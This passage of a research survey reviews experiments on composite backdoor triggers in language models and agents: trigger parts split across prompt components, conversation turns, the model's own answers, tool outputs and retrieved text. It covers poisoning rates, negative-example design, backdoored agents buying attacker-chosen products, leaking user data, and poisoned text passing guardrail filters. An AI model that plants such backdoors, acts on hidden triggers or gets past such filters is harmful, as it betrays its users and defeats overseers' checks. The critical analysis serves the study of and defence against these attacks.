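Here *M* is the model and *L* measures how far its output is from the desired answer. The desired answer is the normal one, *s*, for the clean prompt *p*, and the attacker's, *s*<sub>+</sub>, for the prompt with the full trigger, *p*<sub>+</sub>. For *p*<sub>−</sub>, which contains only part of the trigger, it is still the normal answer. Only the third term penalises a model that reacts to "frankly" alone. Such a model could do perfectly on the first two terms, because every prompt with the full trigger contains the word and clean prompts almost never do.

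An attacker who wants negative examples for every kind of partial trigger needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 kinds. Huang and colleagues reach this figure by adding up the ways to include one part, two parts and so on up to *n* − 1:

| Parts | Ways to include some but not all | Total | Negative examples, as a share of the original training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 3 + 3 | 6 | 18% |
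| 5 | 5 + 10 + 10 + 5 | 30 | 90% |

In the last column, the attacker poisons 3% of the data and makes as many negative examples of each kind as poisoned examples, the default in these experiments. The number of examples needed to train a strict AND therefore rises quickly with the number of parts, unless the attacker can leave out most kinds of negative example, as SOS does.

The formula also assumes that each part can occur only in its own component. That is true of an image patch paired with a word, but a word can appear anywhere in a prompt. With two words and two components, each word can be absent, in the instruction or in the input, which makes nine arrangements. Excluding the one with neither word and the correct trigger leaves seven that could activate the backdoor by mistake. Three words and three components leave 62, and five of each leave 7,774. Huang and colleagues tested only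 two components, and concede that with many components an attacker would struggle to prevent every false activation. They also tried putting two words in one or both components, up to four words in total. The attack success rate stayed close to 100%, but they give no false trigger rates for these longer triggers.

### The model first ignored where the words stood

Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with different sets of negative examples. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's answer on the Emotion dataset when 10% of the training data was poisoned.

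| Words in the prompt | No negative examples | Two kinds | Five kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both, each in its own component (attack success) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| only "instantly", in the instruction | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| only "frankly", in the input | 100.0% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| both in the instruction | 95.2% | 44.3% | 1.4% |
| both in the input | 100.0% | 22.6% | 1.7% |
| both, but swapped | 94.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
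| only "frankly", in the instruction | 93.8% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| only "instantly", in the input | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Without negative examples, the model learned "frankly" alone as the trigger. The word activated the backdoor almost every time, even in the instruction, where it had never appeared during training, and "instantly" made no difference. The attack success rate of 100% did not reveal this, as with the seam in the image attack of Lin and colleagues.

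Two kinds of negative example, each containing only one of the trigger words, in its usual component, taught the model to require both words. The backdoor still activated on 44.3% of prompts with both words in the instruction and 22.6% of those with both in the input. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is not very sensitive to position. It seems to have been partly sensitive, though, since the backdoor activated on only 3.0% of prompts with the words swapped, so that neither was in its usual component. After the researchers added all three kinds of prompt as negative examples, every false trigger rate fell below 2%.

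In an agent, the two components might be the user's request and the output of a tool. If the backdoor depends little on where the trigger parts appear, it would suit an attacker who can't control where text ends up, because each part would work from whichever source delivered it. The backdoor would also activate by accident more often. An attacker can avoid those accidents by training the model to require exact positions, but then a part that arrives in the wrong place no longer helps activate the backdoor.

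Separating the trigger words also makes them less conspicuous, but only to someone who inspects each component of the prompt alone. Huang and colleagues measured how much the trigger words changed the text's embedding, as a rough measure of how much they changed its meaning. On the Emotion dataset, two trigger words in the instruction changed the embedding more than twice as much as one did. Measured over the whole prompt, the change was the same whether the words were together or apart. The benefit of spreading a trigger over an agent's observations would likewise depend on whether a filter checks each observation separately.

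Huang and colleagues also tested pairs of an image and a question, with a red patch in the image and the word "perhaps" in the text. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time and false trigger rates stayed below 10%. With less poisoned data, the word alone sometimes activated the backdoor on more than 60% of inputs, while the patch alone almost never did. They suspect that the word has a stronger effect because it has a meaning and the patch has none. Wen and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance between a rare string and an input's length.

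### How much poisoned data the models needed

The next table gives the results on Emotion for three sizes of LLaMA, all trained with five kinds of negative example. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the highest of the seven false trigger rates.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned examples | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (clean model) | 0 | 16.5% / 3.0% | 15.9% / 2.5% | 16.1% / 1.8% |
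| 1% | 160 | 28.1% / 16.7% | 70.0% / 24.4% | 50.8% / 39.4% |
| 3% | 480 | 100.0% / 2.1% | 89.9% / 3.6% | 96.5% / 2.9% |
| 5% | 800 | 98.3% / 0.7% | 100.0% / 1.5% | 50.3% / 0.9% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 99.9% / 1.7% | 98.2% / 2.7% | 100.0% / 1.2% |
| 15% | 2,400 | 100.0% / 2.1% | 99.7% / 2.5% | 99.8% / 1.0% |

The clean models, which serve as a baseline, answer "joy" on about 16% of these prompts, presumably because it is often the right answer. LLaMA-7B's 28.1% with 1% poisoning is therefore only a small effect. At 3% poisoning, its highest false trigger rate is 2.1%, no worse than the clean model's ordinary error rate. At least for the seven arrangements tested, the backdoor then fired almost always when the whole trigger was present and almost never when only part of it was, with no loss of accuracy on normal messages.

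The poisoned share does not include the negative examples. With 3% poisoning, the attacker adds 480 poisoned examples and five sets of 480 negative examples to the 16,000 training messages, for a total of 2,880 altered messages, or 18% of the original number. The attacker cannot easily use fewer negative examples. In another model, GPT-J-6B, halving their number raised the false trigger rate for the instruction word from 3.4% to 35.1%.

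Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more poisoned data, since the 7B model reached stable, high success with 3% poisoning, the 13B model with 5% and the 30B model with 10%. The evidence is weak. With 1% poisoning, both larger models had higher success rates than the 7B model. LLaMA-30B reached 96.5% at 3%, fell to 50.3% at 5% and rose to 100% at 10%, which looks more like unstable training than an effect of size. GPT-J-6B and BLOOM-7B also had lower success rates at 5% than at 3%. Huang and colleagues suggest that at these levels a model can learn the negative examples too well and stop reacting even to the full trigger. They averaged three evaluations per setting but do not report training each model several times, so chance differences between training runs could also explain the dips.

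### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

A much larger experiment seems to contradict the claim about model size. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then random gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13B model's training text.

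Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues always used the same 16,000 messages, so their percentages and counts rise together and their results can't show which of the two matters. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data separately, and they have strong evidence that the count matters more than the percentage for the triggers they tested. The studies' findings on model size do differ, but Souly and colleagues varied size only when training from scratch, whereas Huang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models by training a small set of added weights. The model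 sizes in the two studies also overlap only between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The triggers differ even more. Souly and colleagues used single triggers, whereas a model with a composite trigger has to learn two words in varying positions and learn from negative examples when not to react. They did test the backdoor's precision with strings that looked similar to the trigger, but these were not partial triggers. They leave open whether more complex backdoors need more data. If a composite trigger also needed only 250 poisoned documents, plus five sets of negative examples of the same size, the attacker would have to plant 1,500 documents. That is still very few for a web-scale dataset, but none of these experiments tests whether it would be enough.

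### Trigger words in different messages

In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one part of the trigger in the user's first message and the other in the second. The model was meant to refuse an ordinary request once both parts had appeared. They compare this to secret sharing in cryptography, which divides a message into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. In their experiments, *k* and *n* were both two.

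The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on about 100,000 conversations. In the poisoned conversations, they inserted both parts of a trigger and replaced the assistant's second reply with a refusal. The negative examples contained only one part and kept the normal replies. They tried three types of trigger: a pair of rare letter combinations, a pair of names placed before the user's messages, and a pair of strings that an algorithm had optimised. These types are the "3 triggers" in the paper's abstract. Each trigger has two parts, so the results don't show whether a trigger spread over three messages would work.

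For Mistral-7B with 5% poisoning, the share of conversations in which the model gave the attacker's refusal was as follows:

| Parts in the conversation | Rare letters | Names | Optimised strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both, in the first two messages | 99.1% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| part 1 only | 3.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| part 2 only | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| both, in reverse order | 69.8% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
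| both, with one message in between | 67.9% | 54.4% | 75.6% |
| part 1 in both messages | 18.9% | 0.2% | 75.6% |

In the first three rows, the model appears to have learned to require both parts of the trigger. The last row shows that it can also activate when part 1 appears in both messages and part 2 is absent, a fault that the usual test of single parts would miss. With optimised strings, the model activated on 75.6% of these conversations. With rare letters the rate was 18.9%, but it rose to 73.8% when Tong and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data. The model seems to have learned to count strange strings instead of recognising two particular ones. With names it did recognise both, and repeating the first name almost never activated the backdoor.

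Reversing the order of the parts made little difference for names and optimised strings. An attacker who wants the trigger to work only in a fixed order, as in some attacks on agents, would probably have to train the model for that. Distance mattered more. A single extra message between the parts lowered the success rate by 18 to 43 points, and for optimised strings with 10% poisoning it fell from 99.7% to 11.8%. Tong and colleagues had always put the parts in consecutive messages during training, so more varied training data might help. Even so, two parts won't necessarily work together just because both are somewhere in an agent's context.

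Llama-3-8B learned the backdoor less well. With rare letters and 5% poisoning, the full trigger succeeded in 75.0% of conversations, but the model also gave the refusal in about 38% of those with one part and 36% of those with neither. With 20% poisoning, the success rate rose to 99.7%, and the false trigger rates fell to 16.7% with one part and 8.2% with neither. Tong and colleagues suggest that smaller models learn such backdoors more easily, but comparing a 7B model with an 8B model from a different family gives only weak evidence about the effect of size.

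The position in a conversation can be part of a trigger. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates at a certain turn in the conversation, whatever the user writes. A hybrid version also requires a particular word. The attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss.

### A trigger word in the model's own answer

A model's earlier answers become part of the context for its next one. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this to build a backdoor whose trigger is a word in the model's own earlier answer. The user first asks a harmless question likely to elicit the word "dormant", such as one about volcanoes or unused bank accounts. If the answer contains the word, the model complies with a harmful request in the next message; otherwise, it should refuse as usual.

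The training sets had only 1,000 examples. With 5% poisoning, 50 of them showed the model complying with a harmful request after a first answer containing "dormant". Each had a matching negative example in which the first answer lacked the word and the model refused the request. The rest were ordinary conversations. The researchers trained four models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with 5%, 10% and 20% poisoning.

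The reported attack success rates run from 83.8% to 100%, but count only the trials in which the word had appeared. The first question drew out the word in 22% to 65% of trials. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives an overall success rate of 22% to 64%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues say they chose weaker questions for this test because they also needed enough trials without the word. They report that the word appears almost every time with better questions, so they treat the higher figures as the success rate of the whole attack. That is a reasonable estimate if a determined attacker writes the questions, but it would be too high if the attacker had to wait for a user to raise the right subject.

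The control tests suggest that the word "dormant" was not always the only cue. The Gemma-7B model with 5% poisoning refused 99% of harmful requests that followed an ordinary first exchange, but only 82.7% when the first question was meant to draw out "dormant" and failed. The subject of the question may have become a weak trigger, despite the matched negative examples. This gap was small or absent in most of the other models.

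The researchers also measured a refusal signal in Llama-2-7B, using a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing. They compared 100 pairs of conversations that were identical except for one word in the first answer. In 95 pairs, the refusal signal was weaker when that word was "dormant", although the average fell only from 71.0 to 67.9.

This is only loosely a composite trigger, because one of its two conditions is an openly harmful request, which a safety filter could block. But the word doesn't come from any outside source, so an intermediate filter on incoming text would receive only the harmless question that leads to it. The experiments covered conversations of two exchanges, so they don't show whether the word would still work many steps later in an agent's history.

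### Activation in stages

Researchers who spread a trigger over a conversation usually score the one response that follows once the trigger is complete, as *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) points out. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, instead made the harm grow as more trigger words appeared. They used eight ordinary words and four stages:

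| Different trigger words so far | Stage | Intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 1 | correct reasoning, correct answer |
| 3–4 | 2 | a missing step in the reasoning, correct answer |
| 5–6 | 3 | wrong reasoning, correct answer |
| 7–8 | 4 | wrong reasoning, wrong answer |

Imu and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three collections of reasoning problems. Averaged over the models, stage 4 produced the intended behaviour in 92.2% to 99.1% of tests, depending on the collection, and stage 2 did so in 75.6% to 95.6%. A user who checks only the final answers would notice nothing before stage 4.

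A separate program, which the attacker installs along with the model, counts the different trigger words seen so far. When a new one arrives, the program adds a hidden marker for the current stage to the model's input. The model needs these markers because each word appeared at all four stages during training, so it could not infer the stage from the words alone. When Imu and colleagues removed the markers, average stage 4 success on one collection fell from 96.7% to 1.1%. On another, success at stages 2, 3 and 4 ended up near 50%.

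The model therefore learned something closer to four single triggers, one for each marker, and the accompanying program contains the composite condition. This also explains why the order of the words hardly mattered, with success rates of 83.3% in the original order and 85.6% in others. The result is not evidence that a language model can add up trigger parts over a long conversation by itself. The attacker also needs far more access than someone who only publishes a model, because the program has to run wherever the model does.

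With the counting program, the attack can still work when one of the eight words is missing, whereas a strict AND would need all eight. The count can reach seven without the missing word, and the model then gives wrong answers. If two words are missing, the count stops at six, and the model keeps giving correct answers with faulty reasoning.

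## Experiments on agents: trigger parts that arrive in tool outputs

A user can type an ordinary request and still set off a backdoor in an agent, because the trigger may be on a page the agent opens while it works. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent searches a catalogue, opens product pages and buys something that fits the user's request.

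### A brand name in the search results

The attacker in this experiment wants the agent to favour Adidas. When a user asks for sneakers, the agent searches the whole catalogue as usual. If the results include Adidas sneakers, it buys a pair even when another brand would suit the user better. The trigger is the brand name in the search results, and the attacker doesn't need to put it there because the shop already sells Adidas. Yang and colleagues also built a backdoor triggered by the user's request, in which the word "sneakers" makes the agent add "Adidas" to its first search.

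They had GPT-4 write up to 50 poisoned records of shopping sessions for each attack. They added these to AgentInstruct, a collection of agent sessions on six kinds of task, about 350 of them from WebShop, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on the mixture. Each model then handled 100 requests for sneakers:

| Poisoned sessions | Share of WebShop sessions | Success, trigger in observation | Success, trigger in request |
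| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean model) | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 17% | 37% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 48% | 51% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 49% | 73% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 50% | 83% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 78% | 100% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 78% | 100% |

The clean model's 9% presumably reflects cases where an Adidas pair was a sensible choice anyway. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model finds it harder to learn to react to a trigger in an observation than to one in the request. The comparison isn't exact, because the two backdoors also teach different actions, with one changing the search and the other changing the choice of product.

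The researchers kept only requests for which a normal search returned Adidas products, so the trigger always reached the agent, and the 78% is the success rate once it has. Performance on other tasks changed little. On sneaker requests, the average reward, which scores how well the purchase fits the request, fell from 64.5 to 40.0. The added training data may account for some of that drop, because a model trained on 50 extra clean sessions scored 54.8.

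The trigger for this backdoor is a single brand name in one observation. With a composite trigger, the agent's next action would also have to depend on what it read several steps earlier.

### Three parts in a fixed order

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, spread a three-part trigger over a WebShop session. Their attacker trains the agent and offers it to the public, and wants it to buy the most expensive item in the shop whatever the user asked for. The attack unfolds in three steps:

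1. The user's request contains the first part, the rare string "tq". The agent ignores the request and takes the attacker's first action, which leads towards the expensive item.
2. The page that comes back contains the second part. Having seen both parts, the agent takes the second malicious action.
3. The next page contains the third part, and the agent takes the third malicious action.

Each part triggers its malicious action only if the agent has already seen and acted on all the earlier parts, so the parts must arrive in order. In symbols, the *k*-th malicious action requires that the current observation contains part *k* and that the set of parts already acted on is exactly {1, …, *k* − 1}. The third part does nothing if the second never appeared, even after "tq". Most of the conversation models that Tong and colleagues trained ignored order, but their training data had no examples with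 the parts in the wrong order. Qiu and colleagues included such examples.

The second and third parts are strings that the shop already displays. To find them, a program picks a target product, records a route from the first search to the purchase, and looks for word combinations that return only that product. The attacker needs only to read the shop, not write to it. This removes one of the main obstacles to delivering a trigger through tool outputs, at least for a site that the attacker can explore beforehand and that changes little afterwards.

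The parts also do not arrive independently. Once "tq" is in the user's request, the backdoored agent's first malicious action brings up the page with the second part, and its second action brings up the page with the third. The attacker therefore only has to get "tq" into the request, and Qiu and colleagues assume that the attacker wrote it.

### Four kinds of training data

The researchers split 3,537 expert shopping sessions into single steps, so each training example pairs a history with the right next action. They then mixed four kinds of example. The shares below follow from the mixing ratios they give for the text models.

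| Kind of example | What the history contains | Action the model learns | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | an ordinary session, up to some step | the expert's next action | 71% |
| Valid chain | all the parts due so far, in order | the next malicious action | 20% |
| Interrupted chain | the earlier parts, but not the one due now | rollback | 9%, together with the next row |
| Out of sequence | a later part without an earlier one | rollback | |

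The last two kinds are negative examples that train the model to answer a partial trigger with a rollback action, which stops the malicious sequence and keeps the agent on the user's task. The training data cover all six kinds of partial trigger at the third step. The rarest, which has the second and third parts without "tq", gets only about 35 examples.

A rollback hides the backdoor from anyone who checks only the final purchase. But the rollback is itself a response to part of the trigger, and a clean agent would have no reason to leave a page because of one string on it. A user who wanted the expensive item might find that the agent keeps backing out of its page. A tester who compared the backdoored agent with a clean one page by page could notice this without knowing the full trigger.

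### Results on 393 shopping sessions

Qiu and colleagues trained four text models and one that also reads images of the shop's pages. They tested each on 393 sessions, scoring the three steps separately:

| Model | Success at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Highest false trigger rate | Lowest correction rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentLM-7B | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
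| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (images) | 0.99, 1.00, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The correction rate is how often the agent responds to a partial trigger with a rollback. Llama 3.1 scored only 0.57 when the session contained "tq" and the third part but not the second. Its false trigger rate in the same condition was 0.00, so in the other 43% of sessions it failed to roll back as trained but did not take the malicious action.

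All four text models meet Lian and colleagues' strict definition of a trigger that needs all its parts, which none of their 180 image classifiers did. The obvious difference is the training data, since Qiu and colleagues included negative examples for every partial trigger they later tested. Their results therefore show that a model can learn a strict, ordered condition, but are weaker evidence about arrangements outside the training set, such as a longer gap between the parts.

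An attack also has to succeed at all three steps. The separate test sets suggest that the researchers scored each step on a history in which the earlier steps had succeeded. If so, the chance of completing all three is the product of their rates, which for Llama 3.1 is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92.

For the image model, the paper's summary table lists success at step 3 as 1.00, but its detailed table lists it as 0.75. The lower figure is more credible because the summary row is identical to AgentLM-7B's, which looks like a copying error. The summary table also lists a correction rate of 0.99 at step 3, but the detailed results include a rate of 0.26 for the third part alone.

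Two more versions of the backdoor, both in AgentLM-7B, used different first parts and goals. With "cf" as the first part and products between $40 and $80 as the goal, the agent took the third malicious action in 20% of sessions that contained only the first two parts. With the ordinary word "exactly" as the first part and a particular brand as the goal, no partial trigger activated the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues write that the rare string "cf" gave slightly sharper boundaries, but in these results the boundaries were sharper with "exactly". The ordinary word would also suit an attacker better because users might type it unprompted, but it would sometimes start the chain for users the attacker had no interest in.

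### Did the backdoor make the agents better shoppers?

Qiu and colleagues report that the backdoor "paradoxically" improved the agents on normal tasks. They compared three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned only on the clean examples, and one fine-tuned on the full mixture, including the backdoor examples. The figures are the share of ordinary shopping tasks that each version completed.

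| Model | Original | Clean examples only | With backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentLM-7B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The gain for AgentLM-7B looks real, since on the same 200 tasks the backdoored version completed 28 that the clean version failed, and failed only 4 that the clean version completed. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to the rollback examples, from which they say the model learns to back out of an unexpected page. A model trained only on expert sessions doesn't learn how to recover, they argue, because those sessions never go wrong.

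That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the benefit comes from the rollback examples, not the backdoor. There is no comparison with a model trained on clean sessions and rollbacks without malicious actions. If such a model did equally well, an honest developer could get the same benefit without the backdoor.

The other models' results give the claim little support. AgentEvol-7B only returned to its original score. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which had no earlier training on WebShop, did about half as well with the backdoor as with clean examples alone. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the different trend but stress that the backdoored versions still beat the originals. The originals completed only 0% or 1% of the tasks, though, so almost any training on WebShop would have improved them.

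They also tested robustness by replacing some of the shop's pages with random ones. The backdoored AgentLM-7B completed 47% of tasks, against 39% for the clean version. Nearly all of that advantage came from sessions in which no random page appeared. When one did appear, the backdoored agent completed 1.8% of tasks (one of about 56) and the clean agent completed none. AgentEvol-7B completed 8.8%, or about five tasks. When the first page was blank, the backdoored AgentEvol-7B clearly led the clean version, 0.78 to 0.55, but the backdoored AgentLM-7B led by only 0.61 to 0.59. With the third page blank, the backdoored AgentLM-7B completed 3% of tasks, fewer than the original model's 7%.

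Syros and colleagues also found that a backdoored model can outscore a clean one, on a test of tasks done in a computer terminal. Backdoor training lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 31.0% to 24.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks then raised it to 35.6%. An attacker can therefore repair the damage from backdoor training and still offer an attractive model. The comparison does not show that a backdoor makes a model more capable, because the clean model did not receive the reinforcement learning.

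Llama 3.1 also shows that this kind of attack requires little skill from the model. It completed 3% of ordinary tasks but took the attacker's actions at least 95% of the time. An ordinary request can be for anything in the catalogue, while the attacker's actions always lead to the same product, so the model can memorize them.

### A string in a file and a tool on the list

Syros and colleagues tested a two-part trigger in working coding agents. The first part is a string in a tool result, such as a file name or a line in a file. The second is a particular tool in the list that the harness offers the model. They chose CronList, a tool specific to the Claude Code harness, so that the backdoor would work only for people who use that program.

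They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and made negative examples for each part alone. They also shuffled the order of the tools, so that the models had to recognise the tool itself and could not go by its place in the list. The table shows how often each model took the harmful action in Claude Code:

| In the model's context | 4B model | 9B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| string and tool | 62.8% | 95.0% |
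| string only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| tool only | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| neither | 0.0% | 1.0% |

In Pi, another harness, the string never activated the backdoor. This is good evidence that a model can learn a strict AND between something it reads in a file and something else in its context, under conditions close to real use. The second condition may have lowered the backdoor's success rate in the smaller model. With the string as the only trigger and the same amount of poisoning, that rate was between 84% and 95%, depending on the harmful action.

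However, only one of the two parts has to arrive in outside text. The second comes from the list of tools, which the harness sends at every step, so it is always present for the intended victims. An attacker who wanted both parts to come from files or web pages would have to get the agent to read both.

The single-trigger tests show that even one part can fail to reach the agent without any filtering. Syros and colleagues placed the string in five public code repositories, where an ordinary task should lead the agent to it, and ran each task 20 times. They calculated the success rate only from runs in which the string surfaced. For one harmful action with the 4B model, it surfaced in 90 of 100 runs. On a repository where the task was to list and describe the test files, it surfaced in 11 of 20 runs, and the attack succeeded in all 11, which counts as a 100% success rate. They report an average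 of 94.8% for this action, but the attack succeeded in 85 of the 100 runs. If the parts of a composite trigger were in different files, the agent could miss any one of them.

These repositories also differed from the training tasks, which made the single trigger much less reliable. With one poisoned session for every four clean ones, it worked in 86% to 100% of held-out tasks like those in training, but in only 33% to 63% of tasks in the new repositories. With one poisoned session for every ten clean ones, or a lower proportion, it never worked in the new repositories. Qiu and colleagues trained and tested in the same shop with the same strings, so their near-perfect rates correspond to the easier test, on tasks like those in training.

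The Qwen3.5 models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned sessions included reasoning that mentions the trigger and states the planned action. When Syros and colleagues removed those sentences, the backdoor's success rate in the new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to 0.0% for the 9B model. The backdoor therefore depended on text that anyone monitoring the model's reasoning could read. They removed the reasoning only in single-trigger tests, so it is unknown whether a composite trigger would also depend on it.

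### Trigger words that come back in retrieved text

Tool outputs can also keep a backdoor active after the user has triggered it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a backdoored assistant that looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker in what appears to be an ordinary search request. The trigger is one to five everyday terms from some field, such as the names of two streaming programs in the same question. The attacker wants to reach the people who are likely to use those terms together.

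They fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, on 2,500 examples for each set of words. The backdoor activated on 94.3% to 98.8% of questions with the full set. On 5,000 general questions, it activated 0.8% to 1.2% of the time with one-word triggers and 0.1% with five-word triggers.

Zhang and Pei call these sets conjunctions, but they did not test whether every word must be present, as that term implies. Their general questions would rarely contain any of the words, so the low false positive rates don't show how the model responds to a question with one word out of two. The clean training examples contained no trigger words, and Huang and colleagues found that a model trained without negative examples can react to one word alone. Success also rose with the number of words, whereas it would probably fall if each word were a further condition that the model might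 miss. The rise fits a model that has learned to recognise the subject, or a few of the words.

After the first activation, the attacker's server answers the disguised search with useful text that contains other trigger words from the same field. The assistant repeats some of these words in its reply, which stays in the conversation, so they can reactivate the backdoor even when the user's next message contains no trigger word. A word in the model's own answer also activates the backdoor by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, but in this attack the words come from the attacker's text.

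Zhang and Pei tested whether such text would get past components that screen retrieved passages. They added it to the top 100 results from a collection of 10,000 documents and had a reranker, a program that sorts passages by relevance, choose the best five. The attacker's text was among the five 88.6% of the time. It got past both the reranker and a filter 86.7% of the time with NeMo Guardrails and 81.2% with LLM Guard. Text that openly asked for personal details did far worse, at 40.3% and 27.1%. Text that contained only relevant information passed these filters most often, about 99% of the time.

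They estimated that the attacker would collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns if the user cooperated fully. They calculated this by multiplying the 97% activation rate by the delivery rate, and did not run the filters and the backdoored model together over several turns. The estimate effectively treats the turns as independent, but a passage that the filter blocks cannot supply the words for the next activation, so one failure may end the chain. Their printed formula, however, counts a turn only if all the earlier ones succeeded, and it gives between 5.2 and 6.1 details, depending on the filter. With users less willing to continue, their own estimates fall as low as 0.8.

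### What "persistence" measures in BackdoorAgent

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a common test bench for attacks on agents. They divide an agent's work into three stages: planning, where the model decides what to do; memory, where it retrieves stored text; and tools, where it acts and reads the result. They insert each attack at one stage and record what happens at every later step. The four test agents answer questions, write code, use websites and drive a simulated vehicle.

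According to their abstract, triggers persisted on GPT models in 43.58% of attacks at the planning stage, 77.97% at the memory stage and 60.28% at the tool stage. A reader would take this to mean that the trigger, or its influence, was still there some steps later. The same numbers appear in the results as average attack success rates:

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
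| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

Averaging attack success rates reproduces the GPT row. The planning figure averages six rates, from one attack on two models in three tasks. The memory figure averages three attacks and the tools figure two. None of these figures measures how long a trigger lasts. They also leave out the website task, where no attack on the one GPT model tested succeeded more than 9% of the time. Including it would lower the figures to about 37% for planning, 68% for memory and 52% for tools.

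The 60.28% figure combines two very different attacks. AdvAgent, which manipulates what a web agent sees, averaged 88% success on the GPT models, and DemonAgent averaged 33%. DemonAgent is more relevant here because, as Syros and colleagues describe it, it splits its trigger into encrypted fragments. Its success on GPT models ranged from 4% in the coding task to 83% in the driving task. The two attacks differ in many other ways, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the splitting, but it does not suggest that an attack can be split into pieces without becoming less successful.

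Feng and colleagues found that attacks often leave an agent's normal work intact. For example, one memory attack on the coding agent succeeded 88.3% of the time with the model Qwen2.5-72B, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. In the driving task, where each action changes what the agent sees next, small disturbances grew into large errors. One planning attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on every open model in the driving task, compared with at most 22% in the coding task.

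These results bear only indirectly on composite backdoors. Feng and colleagues implement each attack by changing only one component of the running agent, so no test requires one trigger part from memory and another from a tool. They also ran most of the attacks on closed commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the tests therefore appear to measure how an ordinary model reacts to poisoned text, rather than behaviour that an attacker has trained into it. Running the same inputs without the manipulated component gives the agent's normal accuracy, but doesn't show whether an attack succeeded because of the poisoned text alone or because of trained-in behaviour.

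### The attacker supplies the model, and no filter removes a part

In all the experiments with trained backdoors, the researchers acted as an attacker who fine-tunes the model and hands it over. Yang and colleagues also considered an attacker who only supplies the training data. The trained models had 4 to 20 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. WebShop is a fixed simulation, so no advertisements, price changes or redesigned pages can interfere with a string that the attacker found earlier. The coding tests used real harnesses and repositories, but the researchers inserted the trigger string themselves.

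None of these studies reports how often a complete composite attack succeeds with a working filter between the tools and the model. Zhang and Pei come closest, because they measured delivery and activation separately. Qiu and colleagues blanked out whole pages, much as a strict filter might, but counted only how many ordinary tasks the agents then completed. Their partial-trigger tests indicate how filtering would affect the attack. When AgentLM-7B had "tq" and the second part but not the third, it took the third malicious action in 1% of sessions and rolled back in 99%. A filter that removed the third part would therefore have stopped the purchase almost every time, and a user would have seen the agent return to the task.

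## Experiments on retrieved documents and stored memory

An agent that searches a document collection receives only a few short passages, so a trigger split across two documents works only if the search returns the passages containing both parts.

### How a passage reaches the model

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, describe the usual steps:

1. The system cuts each document into short pieces called chunks. Nie and colleagues tested chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters, and the shortest hold about twenty words.
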